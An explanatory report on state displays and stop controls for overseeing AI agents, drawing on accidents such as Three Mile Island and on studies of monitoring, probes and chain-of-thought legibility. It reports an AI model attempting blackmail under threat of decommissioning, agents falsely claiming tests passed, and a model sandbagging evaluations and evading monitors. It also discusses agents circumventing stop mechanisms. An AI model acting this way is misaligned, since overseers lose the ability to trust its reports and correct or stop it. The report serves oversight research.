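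Toyota had a sensible reason for requiring a three-second hold, since a driver who brushed the button by accident could otherwise lose engine power on a motorway. But the hold also delayed necessary stops. Toyota's later cars also accept several short presses in quick succession. In 2011 the US road safety regulator proposed a common rule that a half-second press would be enough. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, calls for "a single human action" (quoted by Perez).

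Designers of agents face the same choice when they add an "Are you sure?" box to a stop control. The box protects a long job from a stray click, but the agent may take several more actions while the operator reads it. Unlike the Lexus, the program running the agent can hold the agent's next request at the first press and then ask for confirmation. If the press was accidental, the operator can resume the job with nothing lost.

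### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

To stop a machine at the right moment, an operator has to know what it is doing. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a lamp misled the operators for more than two hours.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened, as intended, to let some of it out. The reactor shut itself down. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system cut the electric power that held the valve open, but the valve stuck open instead of closing.

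The lamp on the control panel showed only whether the valve's power was on, not whether the valve was open. When the power went off, the lamp went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. It was still open, and cooling water kept escaping through it. Another instrument appeared to show that the circuit held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They closed a second valve behind the first after 2 hours and 22 minutes, when a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected a leak. By then, about half of the reactor core had melted or would melt.

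The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was better evidence, but the valve had leaked slightly for some time and the operators attributed the reading to that. Goedicke and colleagues add that the many alarms did not show the state of the coolant, and that a printer that printed one line at a time fell too far behind to help with decisions. Staff at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, made a similar mistake in 2014. According to Perez, alarms there indicated high pressure, which the staff blamed on a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers. When a fault has a familiar and harmless explanation, people may accept it and not use the stop control.

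The lamp at Three Mile Island showed the valve's commanded state, which is the position the controls had signalled it to take. The operators needed its actual state, which only a measurement at the valve could have given them. This lesson applies to agents more directly than any other from these accidents, because the same mistake is so easy to make in software. A running program has an immediate record of the commands it has sent, but it has to query the bank, file store or mail server to find out what they achieved. A screen that changes to "Stopped" as soon as the program sends a stop signal has the same flaw as the lamp.

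A screen that relies on an agent's own account of its work can mislead operators. When a filing agent reports that it has removed 41 duplicates, the model has generated that statement, so the operator needs to compare it with a fresh list of files from the drive. If the two conflict, the operator should trust the drive. Outside sources such as a drive or a bank can also be slow or mistaken, so the display sometimes has to show "unknown". At Three Mile Island, somebody would have looked at the pipe temperature with more suspicion if the valve's lamp had been marked "unknown".

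### Who was steering the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman was having trouble controlling both course and speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor at the neighbouring station to take over speed control. The crew made the change on touchscreens and accidentally transferred the steering too.

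Nobody on the destroyer's bridge realised that steering control was at the station beside the helmsman. He found that his wheel had no effect and reported that the ship had lost steering. The ship began to turn left. When the order came to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller, because the two throttles were not linked on the screens, and the uneven thrust sharpened the turn. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

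The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also listed the design of the touchscreens as a contributing factor. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

Goedicke and colleagues treat the collision as a case of the gulf of execution, because the screens buried essential controls in menus. But the crew had several ways to steer and used them. They also misunderstood which station was in charge, which is a problem of the gulf of evaluation. Physical throttles would have shown at a glance that the two propellers were running at different speeds, though they would have done less to show which station controlled the steering.

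An agent's controls can change hands in the same way. If the clerk takes over the remaining payments while an administrator is restarting the agent, each may believe the other has given up control. Every screen from which someone could take control should show who controls each part of the job. The destroyer's control system let only one station steer at a time, but the clerk and the agent can both send money at once unless the running program enforces a similar rule.

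### The right number in the wrong mode

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. The classic account of the trouble modes cause is *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits. In a mode error, a person does something that suits the mode she thinks the machine is in but is wrong for its actual mode. Sarter and Woods stressed that cockpit automation had gained many modes and could switch between some of them by itself, for instance on reaching a chosen altitude. Pilots therefore had to keep track of changes they had not asked for.

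An error of this kind probably caused an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter to crash near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992.

1. The crew approached the airport in darkness and cloud and needed to descend at an angle of about 3.3 degrees.
2. The pilots set the descent with a knob. The knob could set either an angle or a vertical speed, and a separate button switched between the two.
3. A pilot dialled in what he took to be 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, so it descended at 3,300 feet a minute.
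4. The small window above the knob showed "-33". In angle mode it would have shown "-3.3".
5. The aircraft descended more than three times as fast as the crew intended. It had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground.
6. About a minute later it hit a mountain ridge. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

The French investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the modes, but considered this one of the most likely explanations. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so that "-3300" no longer looked like an angle.

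The autopilot operated as it was set, and a stop button would have helped only a pilot who knew that something was wrong. The same can happen with an agent that asks for approval before every action in one mode and only once in another. The clerk types "yes", believing that she is approving a single payment, and approves all 59. Separate buttons labeled "Approve 1 payment" and "Approve 59 payments" might help her more than the name of the mode in a corner of the screen.

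Mode confusion may be worse with agents than with aircraft. An autopilot has a fixed set of modes that pilots can study in advance. An agent's behaviour also depends on instructions in ordinary language, which a user can change halfway through a job, and no panel lists every way the agent might interpret them.

### What none of these machines could do

None of these machines could act against its own stop control. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck for mechanical reasons, and it would have stuck whether or not anyone was watching. Perez explains that trains and chemical reactions are hard to stop only because of physics, whereas a capable agent can work out how the halt mechanism operates and find a way around it.

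People have made machines work against their operators before. Attackers built malicious software to reprogram the controllers responsible for safely shutting down a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent might attempt something similar without an outside attacker.

This limits how far a designer can rely on the earlier lessons. Engineers could have fixed the valve lamp by connecting it to a sensor, because the valve could not interfere with the sensor. For an agent, both the measurement and the record of who has control have to come from a place the agent cannot write to. Drills are also less reliable for agents, because an agent that stops in a drill may behave differently when it has a reason to continue, whereas an escalator that stops in a drill will almost certainly stop in an emergency.

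| Case | Failure | Design lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Davis station, 2026 | Riders passed a marked, working button for more than 20 minutes | Let people practise with the stop control before they need it |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The emergency shutdown briefly strengthened the reaction | Work out a safe order for stopping in advance |
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | Shutting down the locomotive released the brakes | Know what the running system is holding in place |
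| Holland Park, 2013 | The alarm stopped the train, but passengers saw no response | Confirm the stop and say what happens next |
| Lexus ES 350, 2009 | The button needed a three-second hold in a moving car | Accept the presses that a frightened person will make |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A lamp showed the command to the valve | Show the measured state, or "unknown" |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Steering moved to another station and nobody noticed | Show who has control, on every screen |
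| Air Inter, 1992 | Similar digits stood for an angle and a speed | Show what an input will do in the current mode |

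## What should a state display show the person in charge?

A person watching an agent must repeatedly decide whether to let it continue, correct it or stop it. Usually she should let it continue, and a good display lets her see that in a few seconds. In the rare case when she should step in, the display must show her that while there is still time to act. Information that doesn't help her make this decision belongs on another page.

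Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to delete the test accounts that the shop's programmers have created in the customer database. The database is live, so customers are placing orders while the agent works, and the agent's credentials let it change or delete anything in the database. An engineer at the shop is responsible for watching the agent but has other work to do.

### From the decision to the display

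Before she lets the agent continue, the engineer needs to know what it is doing and whether that serves the job. The display should therefore show the current action next to the goal and the plan. If it shows only "Deleting 40 accounts", she can't tell whether those are the accounts the shop wanted to delete.

The person in charge also has to know what the agent will do next, because a mistake is easiest to correct before the agent acts. The access rights in use can reveal a mistake even earlier. If the agent should be working on a practice copy of the database but has logged in to the live one, she can see the problem before anything has changed.

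A person in charge who is considering stopping the agent needs a list of its running sub-agents, since the stop has to reach them too. She also needs to know which of the agent's upcoming actions can't be undone. If it is about to rename a file, she can investigate before deciding whether to stop it, but if it is about to delete customer records, she should stop it first.

She also has to know how far she can rely on the screen. A display that lost its connection ten minutes ago looks the same as one showing an idle agent, so each reading should show when it was taken. If someone has already pressed "Stop", the display should show whether the stop took effect. It has to check this at the database, because sending a command doesn't prove that it worked, as Three Mile Island showed.

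Mica Endsley, an American engineer known for her research on pilots, describes situation awareness as a person's grasp of what is going on around them. It has three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean for the person's goals, and projecting what will happen next. The table sorts the eight items by level and lists a suggested source for each item on the shop's display.

| Level | What the display shows | Where the information should come from |
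|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Current action | The running program's record of requests and results |
| Perceive | Access rights in use | The database's own list of logins and permissions |
| Perceive | Running sub-agents | The running program's list, checked against open connections |
| Perceive | Age of the information | A time on every reading |
| Perceive | Effect of an earlier stop | A search of the database for open connections and recent changes |
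| Understand | Goal and plan | The original instruction, and the agent's latest plan beside the actions so far |
| Project | Next action | The request that the running program is about to carry out |
| Project | What nobody can undo | Rules written by the shop's staff, a count of the affected records and the time of the last backup |

Only the plan depends on the agent's description of its own work. Everything else comes from software that the model does not write.

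A log of 200 commands may contain every fact the engineer needs, but she has to work out what they mean together. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the aircraft cockpit as its model, because cockpit instruments give pilots an overview instead of raw data. The paper's agent emails speakers to schedule a university seminar series. Its dashboard logs the messages and also shows which speaker has which date, so the organiser can see that 4 October is still free without opening an email.

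### The shop's screen before a deletion

At 14:05 the agent is still looking for test accounts, and the engineer's screen reads roughly as follows.

- Job: delete the programmers' test accounts.
- Plan: step 2 of 4, list the accounts. Deletion is step 4.
- Now: reading customer records. This job has not changed any live data.
- Access: read, change and delete, in the live customer database.
- Sub-agents: one, comparing the list with recent orders.
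- Next: save the list. This can be undone.
- Last stop: 13:52. All connections closed within two seconds. Restarted at 13:55.
- Database last checked 3 seconds ago.

The person in charge can return to her other work after one glance at the display. If she looks again, she might notice that the agent has permission to delete customer records at a stage when it only needs to read them. She could give it read-only credentials until step 4 without hindering the job.

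By 14:31 the agent has noticed that the test accounts have no phone number, and it requests a command that deletes every account without one. Most of the shop's real customers never gave a phone number either. Staff have set the running program to hold every deletion in the live database, so it holds this one and runs a harmless query to count the records the command would match. The display then switches from the quiet screen to another.

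- Waiting for your decision: delete 48,530 of 61,000 customer accounts.
- The plan listed 318.
- The command would also delete 130,406 orders that belong to these accounts.
- Five of the accounts, with the date of each one's last order.
- Permanent. The last backup is from 03:00, and restoring it would lose every order since then.
- Counted at 14:31:07. Nothing deleted so far. The sub-agent is on hold.

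The engineer can tell that something is wrong from the difference between 318 and 48,530, and the five sample accounts, which have orders from last week, confirm it. The engineer doesn't have to understand the command, which is one line of code and looks sensible.

A poor display could have shown "Cleaning up test accounts" above a moving progress bar at both 14:05 and 14:31. Another common design prints the command at the end of a long log, followed by "Allow?". Like the employee watching the filing agent, the engineer would have seen only what she expected, and she would probably have allowed the command. The agent's own summary might have been even worse, because the model had misclassified these accounts as test accounts and would have described them that way.

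The shop could also make the deletion easier to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as drafts, dry runs and a recycle bin, wherever the task permits. If the program hid the accounts at first and erased them a month later, the word "Permanent" would disappear from the screen and the engineer's mistake would do much less harm. The paper also recommends a preview of the plan and a confirmation before irreversible steps, and the shop's screen already includes both.

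The count can go out of date while the engineer is reading it, so the program should count again when she decides. *EnvOS* (2026) suggests how much a fresh reading can matter, although it tested an AI agent. Data changed silently while an agent based on Claude Opus 5 was working, and the agent failed all ten runs. When the review step showed the live record again, the agent passed all ten. A person who approves an action based on an old record has the same problem.

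### What current products show

Existing products offer part of this. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems, among them Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent, Cursor and a number of research prototypes. Each system had to be open to the public or thoroughly documented, interactive, able to work in several steps and able to use tools. The researchers tried the systems where they could, read the papers, watched demonstrations, and grouped screenshots of the interfaces by function. They arrived at six design patterns:

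- visible thoughts, plans and actions, which the user can follow step by step;
- control transfer, which lets the user interrupt the agent or take over from it;
- watch mode, in which the agent works on sensitive pages, such as a bank's, only under the user's eyes;
- rules that the user writes, for instance about when the agent must ask for approval;
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit;
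- a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach.

A system may show the agent's steps in the chat, beside the agent's cursor or next to the part of the document it is changing, and some systems let the user edit the plan before work begins. Feng and colleagues see two difficulties. The displayed reasoning may not match what happens inside the model, and whether it does is a question about chain of thought that needs separate evidence. The level of detail is also hard to choose, because too little undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user.

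Many developers already show an agent's thoughts, though no law requires it, because users like to see them. Few show what Feng and colleagues call sandbox health, which includes the sandbox's age and any sign that activity has leaked out of it. They therefore want regulators to begin with the displays that developers have the least commercial reason to build. None of the study's six patterns covers the age of the information or the list of running sub-agents, though an operator may need both before she can stop anything. The study, a survey of designs from 2025, did not test whether any of them helped users find errors.

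### How well people find errors in plans and logs

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser for its user, has one of the fuller displays. It shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the system, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

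In the first study, participants supervised three jobs at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. The person and the agent together made mistakes in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve calculations of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

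The second study used finished jobs. Participants saw a question and the agent's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, and a short text linked its claims to screenshots. The third summary, a "specification", listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log was always available.

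| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

Each summary came with its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart itself had a weakness. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the sequence of steps, and an agent can easily carry out a step badly even when the sequence is sensible.

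For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and her team linked the specification to the full log, so that clicking a requirement led to the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance with 12 people. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

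Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements misled users. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. The display was easy to read, but it made the agent's mistake look more credible.

Programmers have similar trouble with code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python a coding agent and six small tasks each. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Although they could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent, they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent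 an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. One task involved a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Almost any test would have passed, but a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. In five cases participants produced evidence of a defect on their own screens and did not recognise it.

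Participants readily saw that the code was faulty when the automatic checks failed and a comment named the problem. A warning also seemed to make them more attentive for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

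The most useful result for designing a display is how much people depended on a visible sign of failure. The engineer at the shop should not have to think of the one query that exposes the mistake. The running program can count the records before every deletion, which makes a hidden defect visible. This works only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated, and a wrong deletion of 318 accounts would look normal.

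### Overload, unearned trust and layers of detail

Some study findings could support showing people less. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies complained about the amount of text, and several still felt overwhelmed by the improved version. A split screen can also divide a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. It reports that participants divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, concentrated on interpreting the agent instead of judging the website, and became more likely to miss the manipulation.

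A person checking an agent's answer doesn't need to see most of what the agent did. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 records of agents working on the web and marked the steps that a person would need in order to check the answer. The agents took about 12 steps per task, and only about three were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts.

A short summary by the agent is a poor replacement, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with their logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report contained four claims. On average the reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and the method of matching claims to actions probably made them look more complete than they were. Any summary leaves things out, but some of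 these reports also included results that nobody had checked. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had run no tests.

The reports had another flaw. They followed an agent's actions when it kept to its plan, but when it departed from the plan, they tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. A screen that compared the report with the plan could therefore show a good match even when the agent had departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, the log and the report together, and marking any claimed result that no action in the log has verified.

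Layers can reconcile this with the complaints about overload. The top layer is a screen like the shop's, with eight short lines. Below it, the engineer can open the plan, with completed actions beside each step, and below that the full log. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes in one before-and-after comparison, so that the user can judge related actions together. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Layers suit this way of working because a developer needs the top layer while watching live and the log when reviewing.

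The bottom layer has to stay accessible because the software that fills the upper layers makes mistakes. HANSEL picks out the web pages that support an agent's answer and opens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and searches. In a study with 14 people, it reduced the time and effort spent on correctly completed tasks. But it misses about one in seven of the pages that matter, and a person who sees only its selection can't tell which ones are missing.

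Layering a display does less to prevent unearned trust. The display that made Magentic-UI's users more confident in wrong answers was layered. Long and colleagues report that the ten people who tried their seminar dashboard became more comfortable delegating to the agent and relied on it more over time. That is good if the agent is reliable, but it doesn't show that these people would have noticed a bad email. More trust in a display is concerning unless people also find more errors with it.

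The source of each line on the display probably matters more than the number of lines. A tick should mean that software outside the model has checked something, and a requirement that nobody has checked should be marked "not checked". This would deliberately make the screen less reassuring. The idea still needs a trial, because participants in these experiments mostly reviewed finished work, and none had to stop an agent that was about to destroy live data.

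The display should automatically show irreversible actions in its top layer, and these may be rare enough to be manageable. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich collected, about one action in 310 matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The list was written for programmers' tools and would probably miss a deletion inside a database, so the shop's staff would have to add their own commands.

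## Can a model's internal state be read well enough to display?

A count from the database was enough to save 48,530 customer accounts at the online shop because somebody had foreseen that a deletion might go wrong. For problems nobody has foreseen, it might help to display what the model represents while it works. Researchers can already read some of these representations well enough to help a specialist investigate a model. The readings are much less suited to an alarm that stops an agent automatically, mainly because false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

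### Actions, written reasoning and activations

A display can draw on the log of actions, the chain of thought or the model's activations. In the shop's case, the log showed the deletion command, and the chain of thought might have shown the reason for it. A probe of the activations might have shown that the model represented the 48,530 accounts as test accounts. That reading would have been accurate, even though the model was mistaken about the accounts.

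A deception lamp would have correctly stayed dark, because the model was mistaken rather than deceptive. A display of internal state therefore can't replace checks against the outside world, such as counting the records.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | What the running program did, and when | The reasons, and anything the model has not yet requested | The user, the deployer and, on its own servers, the developer |
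| Chain of thought | Plans, reasons and doubts, often before the agent acts | Reasoning that the model does without writing it down | The developer; users may get only a summary |
| Activations | Properties that researchers have learned to detect | Everything else, and every reading is an estimate | Whoever runs the model |

### How a linear probe works

A developer might want a display to show whether a chatbot is treating its user as a child. A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, estimates this from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations.

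1. The developer collects conversations and labels each one "child" or "adult".
2. The model processes each conversation, and the developer records the activations at one layer and one point in the text. This gives a list of numbers, h. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the list has 5,120 numbers.
3. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The sum is w·h + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant.
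4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 3 gives about 95% and a sum of −3 gives about 5%.
5. A computer adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the probe on conversations that played no part in the fitting.
6. If the display needs a lamp instead of a percentage, the developer chooses a threshold above which the lamp lights.

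A probe reads activations, h, that the model already computes, so running it takes almost no extra computation. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Their best probes did about as well as a separate language model that read the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

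A good test result shows that the activations contain a pattern that correlates with the label, but it may not be the pattern the developer wanted. If the children in the examples mostly ask about homework, the probe may have learned to detect homework. Even if the probe has found the right pattern, the model may not use that pattern to produce its answers. Researchers can check by changing h along the probe's direction and seeing whether the answers change.

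*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) also describes a theoretical limit of probes. The model computes its activations from its input text, so someone with that whole text and unlimited skill could in principle predict just as much without the probe. In practice, a probe is useful because it may detect, with little computation, what another reader would miss.

### From an essay to a working dashboard

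The idea of showing such readings to ordinary users comes from Viégas and Wattenberg's *The System Model and the User Model* (2023). They pointed out that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, while a chatbot offers only conversation. They guessed that a chatbot contains readable representations of its user (the "user model") and of itself (the "system model"). When writing in Portuguese, ChatGPT addressed a user with masculine forms until she mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones, which suggested that it had a user model. A system model might include whether the chatbot was producing fact or fiction.

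Viégas and Wattenberg called their essay speculative and had not tested its ideas. They expected plain gauges and lights to work better than a cartoon face, which would suggest more about the machine than the data justified. They also thought an unsteady reading could be useful. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the car's view of the road is imperfect.

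A year later they and ten others built a working version, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Their dashboard, TalkTuner, used linear probes on the Llama 2 model. They chose probes over asking the chatbot to explain its answers because language models often give convincing but false explanations. The dashboard showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage. The user could correct an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

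The team had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so it generated 13,900 artificial ones by having language models play users. On artificial conversations not used to train them, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. The researchers then tested whether the model used this information by altering its activations and comparing its answers to 30 questions per attribute. In 93% to 100% of cases, another language model could tell which answer went with which kind of user. For instance, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to "low".

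Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Accuracy on artificial conversations was 94% or more, so a developer who had tested only on those would have overstated the dashboard's accuracy with real users. Over all turns, the estimates were right 59% of the time for women and 70% for men.

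Nearly half the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after lowering the socioeconomic setting. Three received longer and more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its picture of them, but the stereotypes they discovered often reduced that trust.

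Seven participants worried about privacy, and three of them feared targeted advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's estimates of them. One participant nevertheless said that if the chatbot was going to have a model of her, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. On average, participants rated their desire to see the estimates at 6.1 on a seven-point scale.

The study was small, and most participants were students or researchers, so these proportions may not hold for the wider public. The chatbot gave advice, and nobody had to stop it from doing anything. The study's most useful result for state displays came from the model's errors about users. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model represented him as a woman. The display was wrong about him, but it explained the chatbot's behaviour and gave him a way to correct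 it.

### What later work has added

*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports that the company Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce were building displays of chatbots' internal features. Google has also deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests in the public version of Gemini. These probes classify what a user has asked for, which is easier than detecting what an agent intends.

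Kramár and colleagues found, however, that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This matters for agents, whose prompts can be very long because they include the whole job so far. One cause of the poor results is that when a probe averages its scores over a long document, one harmful paragraph may hardly change the average. The team got better results from probes that used the highest-scoring passages, but their methods did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

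Each of these probes looks for something a researcher chose in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need such a choice. The method, called the "Jacobian lens", turns activations into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to use, now or later, even if it never writes them.

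The method measures how a small change in one layer's activations affects the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later points. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a table of numbers, J. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then by the table the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the readout. The averaging is meant to filter out effects peculiar to one text, leaving what the model could generally put into words.

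In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that reads a company's emails. It learned from them that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission the assistant that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" at the mention of the decommissioning. The readout also included "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model represented the scenario as a test. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers suppressed its representations of the scenario as a test. This is good evidence that these representations affect what the model does.

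Working out what a word refers to is harder than obtaining it from the model's internal state. "Fake" appeared when a model recognised a test, but also when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that search results made up by an auditor were false, and when Opus 4.6 invented a software bug after failing to find the real one. A specialist with the transcript can tell these cases apart, but an operator who sees only the word "fake" on a screen can't. Only the third case is a reason to stop the agent.

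Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the model's representations only approximately. In its basic form, it can show only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. They also don't claim that it shows all of a model's strategic reasoning, since a well-practised behaviour might run without the representations it captures. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside author has reproduced a small example on an openly available model, but the audits of Claude are Anthropic's tests of its own models.

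### Written reasoning as a fragile window

An operator can read a chain of thought without a probe or a lens, so it is the most convenient of these sources. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it is also informative because of how today's models work. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers allow, the model has to continue it in the text it writes, which serves as its working memory. People can usually read this text because models learn from human writing.

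Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write out from reasoning that it only tends to write out. A model must write out some of its reasoning to do a hard enough task. On easier tasks models often write out their reasoning anyway, and monitors have caught misbehaviour this way. One model, for example, wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. But the tendency to write out reasoning could fade, and even on hard tasks a model might leave out the part that would worry an operator. Some harmful actions also take little reasoning, as when the shop's agent could have emptied the database with a single line.

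A model's written reasoning could stop being a reliable guide to its internal state for several reasons. If a developer rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If the developer also rewards reasoning for looking harmless, the text may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. Newer designs may let models do more of their reasoning in activations rather than in text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that technical and commercial pressures could make written reasoning less reliable.

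Researchers have begun to measure the decline in how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it includes what a reader would need to reach the same answer). *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that this monitoring can't yet support a robust safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

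OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reports that the model's safety documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

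OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It also says Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from the same loss of visibility. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

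Astra also uses a "looped" design that passes activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, which lets the model do more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

A state display that includes written reasoning should therefore say that the reasoning may be incomplete. An operator who sees a threat to delete the backups has a reason to step in, but seeing nothing alarming is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. That evidence is weaker for Astra than for the model before it.

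### A warning lamp that is right once in 54 times

Suppose a probe lights a lamp when it detects that an agent is about to deceive its operator. The lamp has a sensitivity of 95%, so it lights in 95 of every 100 turns in which the agent is about to deceive, and a specificity of 95%, so it stays dark in 95 of every 100 turns in which the agent is not. If the agent is about to deceive in one of every 1,000 turns, then 100,000 turns produce the following results.

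| | Lamp lights | Lamp stays dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is about to deceive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Agent is not | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are correct, or about one in 54. The lamp makes errors at the same rate in both rows, but the second row contains 999 times as many turns.

If every warning stopped the agent, it would stop about once every 20 turns, nearly always because of a false alarm. Staff would soon disconnect the lamp, as some truck drivers switch off a brake assistant that brakes when it shouldn't. For half of the warnings to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

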